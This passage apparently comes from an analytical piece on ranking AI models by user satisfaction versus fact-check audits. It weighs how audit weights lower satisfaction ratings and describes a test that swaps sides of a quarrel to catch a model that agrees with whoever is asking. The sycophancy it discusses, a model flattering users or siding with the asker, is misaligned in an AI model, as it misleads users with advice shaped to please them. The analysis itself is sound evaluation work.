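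An operator could still test for consistency on such requests by describing the same quarrel once from each side and checking whether the model agrees with whoever is asking. This would detect a model that always sides with the user, but not one that gives everyone the same bad advice.

Giving less weight to ratings also has drawbacks for users. In the example above, an audit weight of 25% lowers the provider's satisfaction rating by about 20%, and a weight of 50% lowers it by about 45%. Some of that drop only reflects less flattery, but real ratings also depend on whether an answer was clear, kind or short enough to use, which fact checks don't measure. People may reasonably want different things from an answer to the same question, and an audit replaces some of their judgement with the operator's view of which sources are credible. Users who dislike the result can move to a router that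 still ranks by satisfaction alone.
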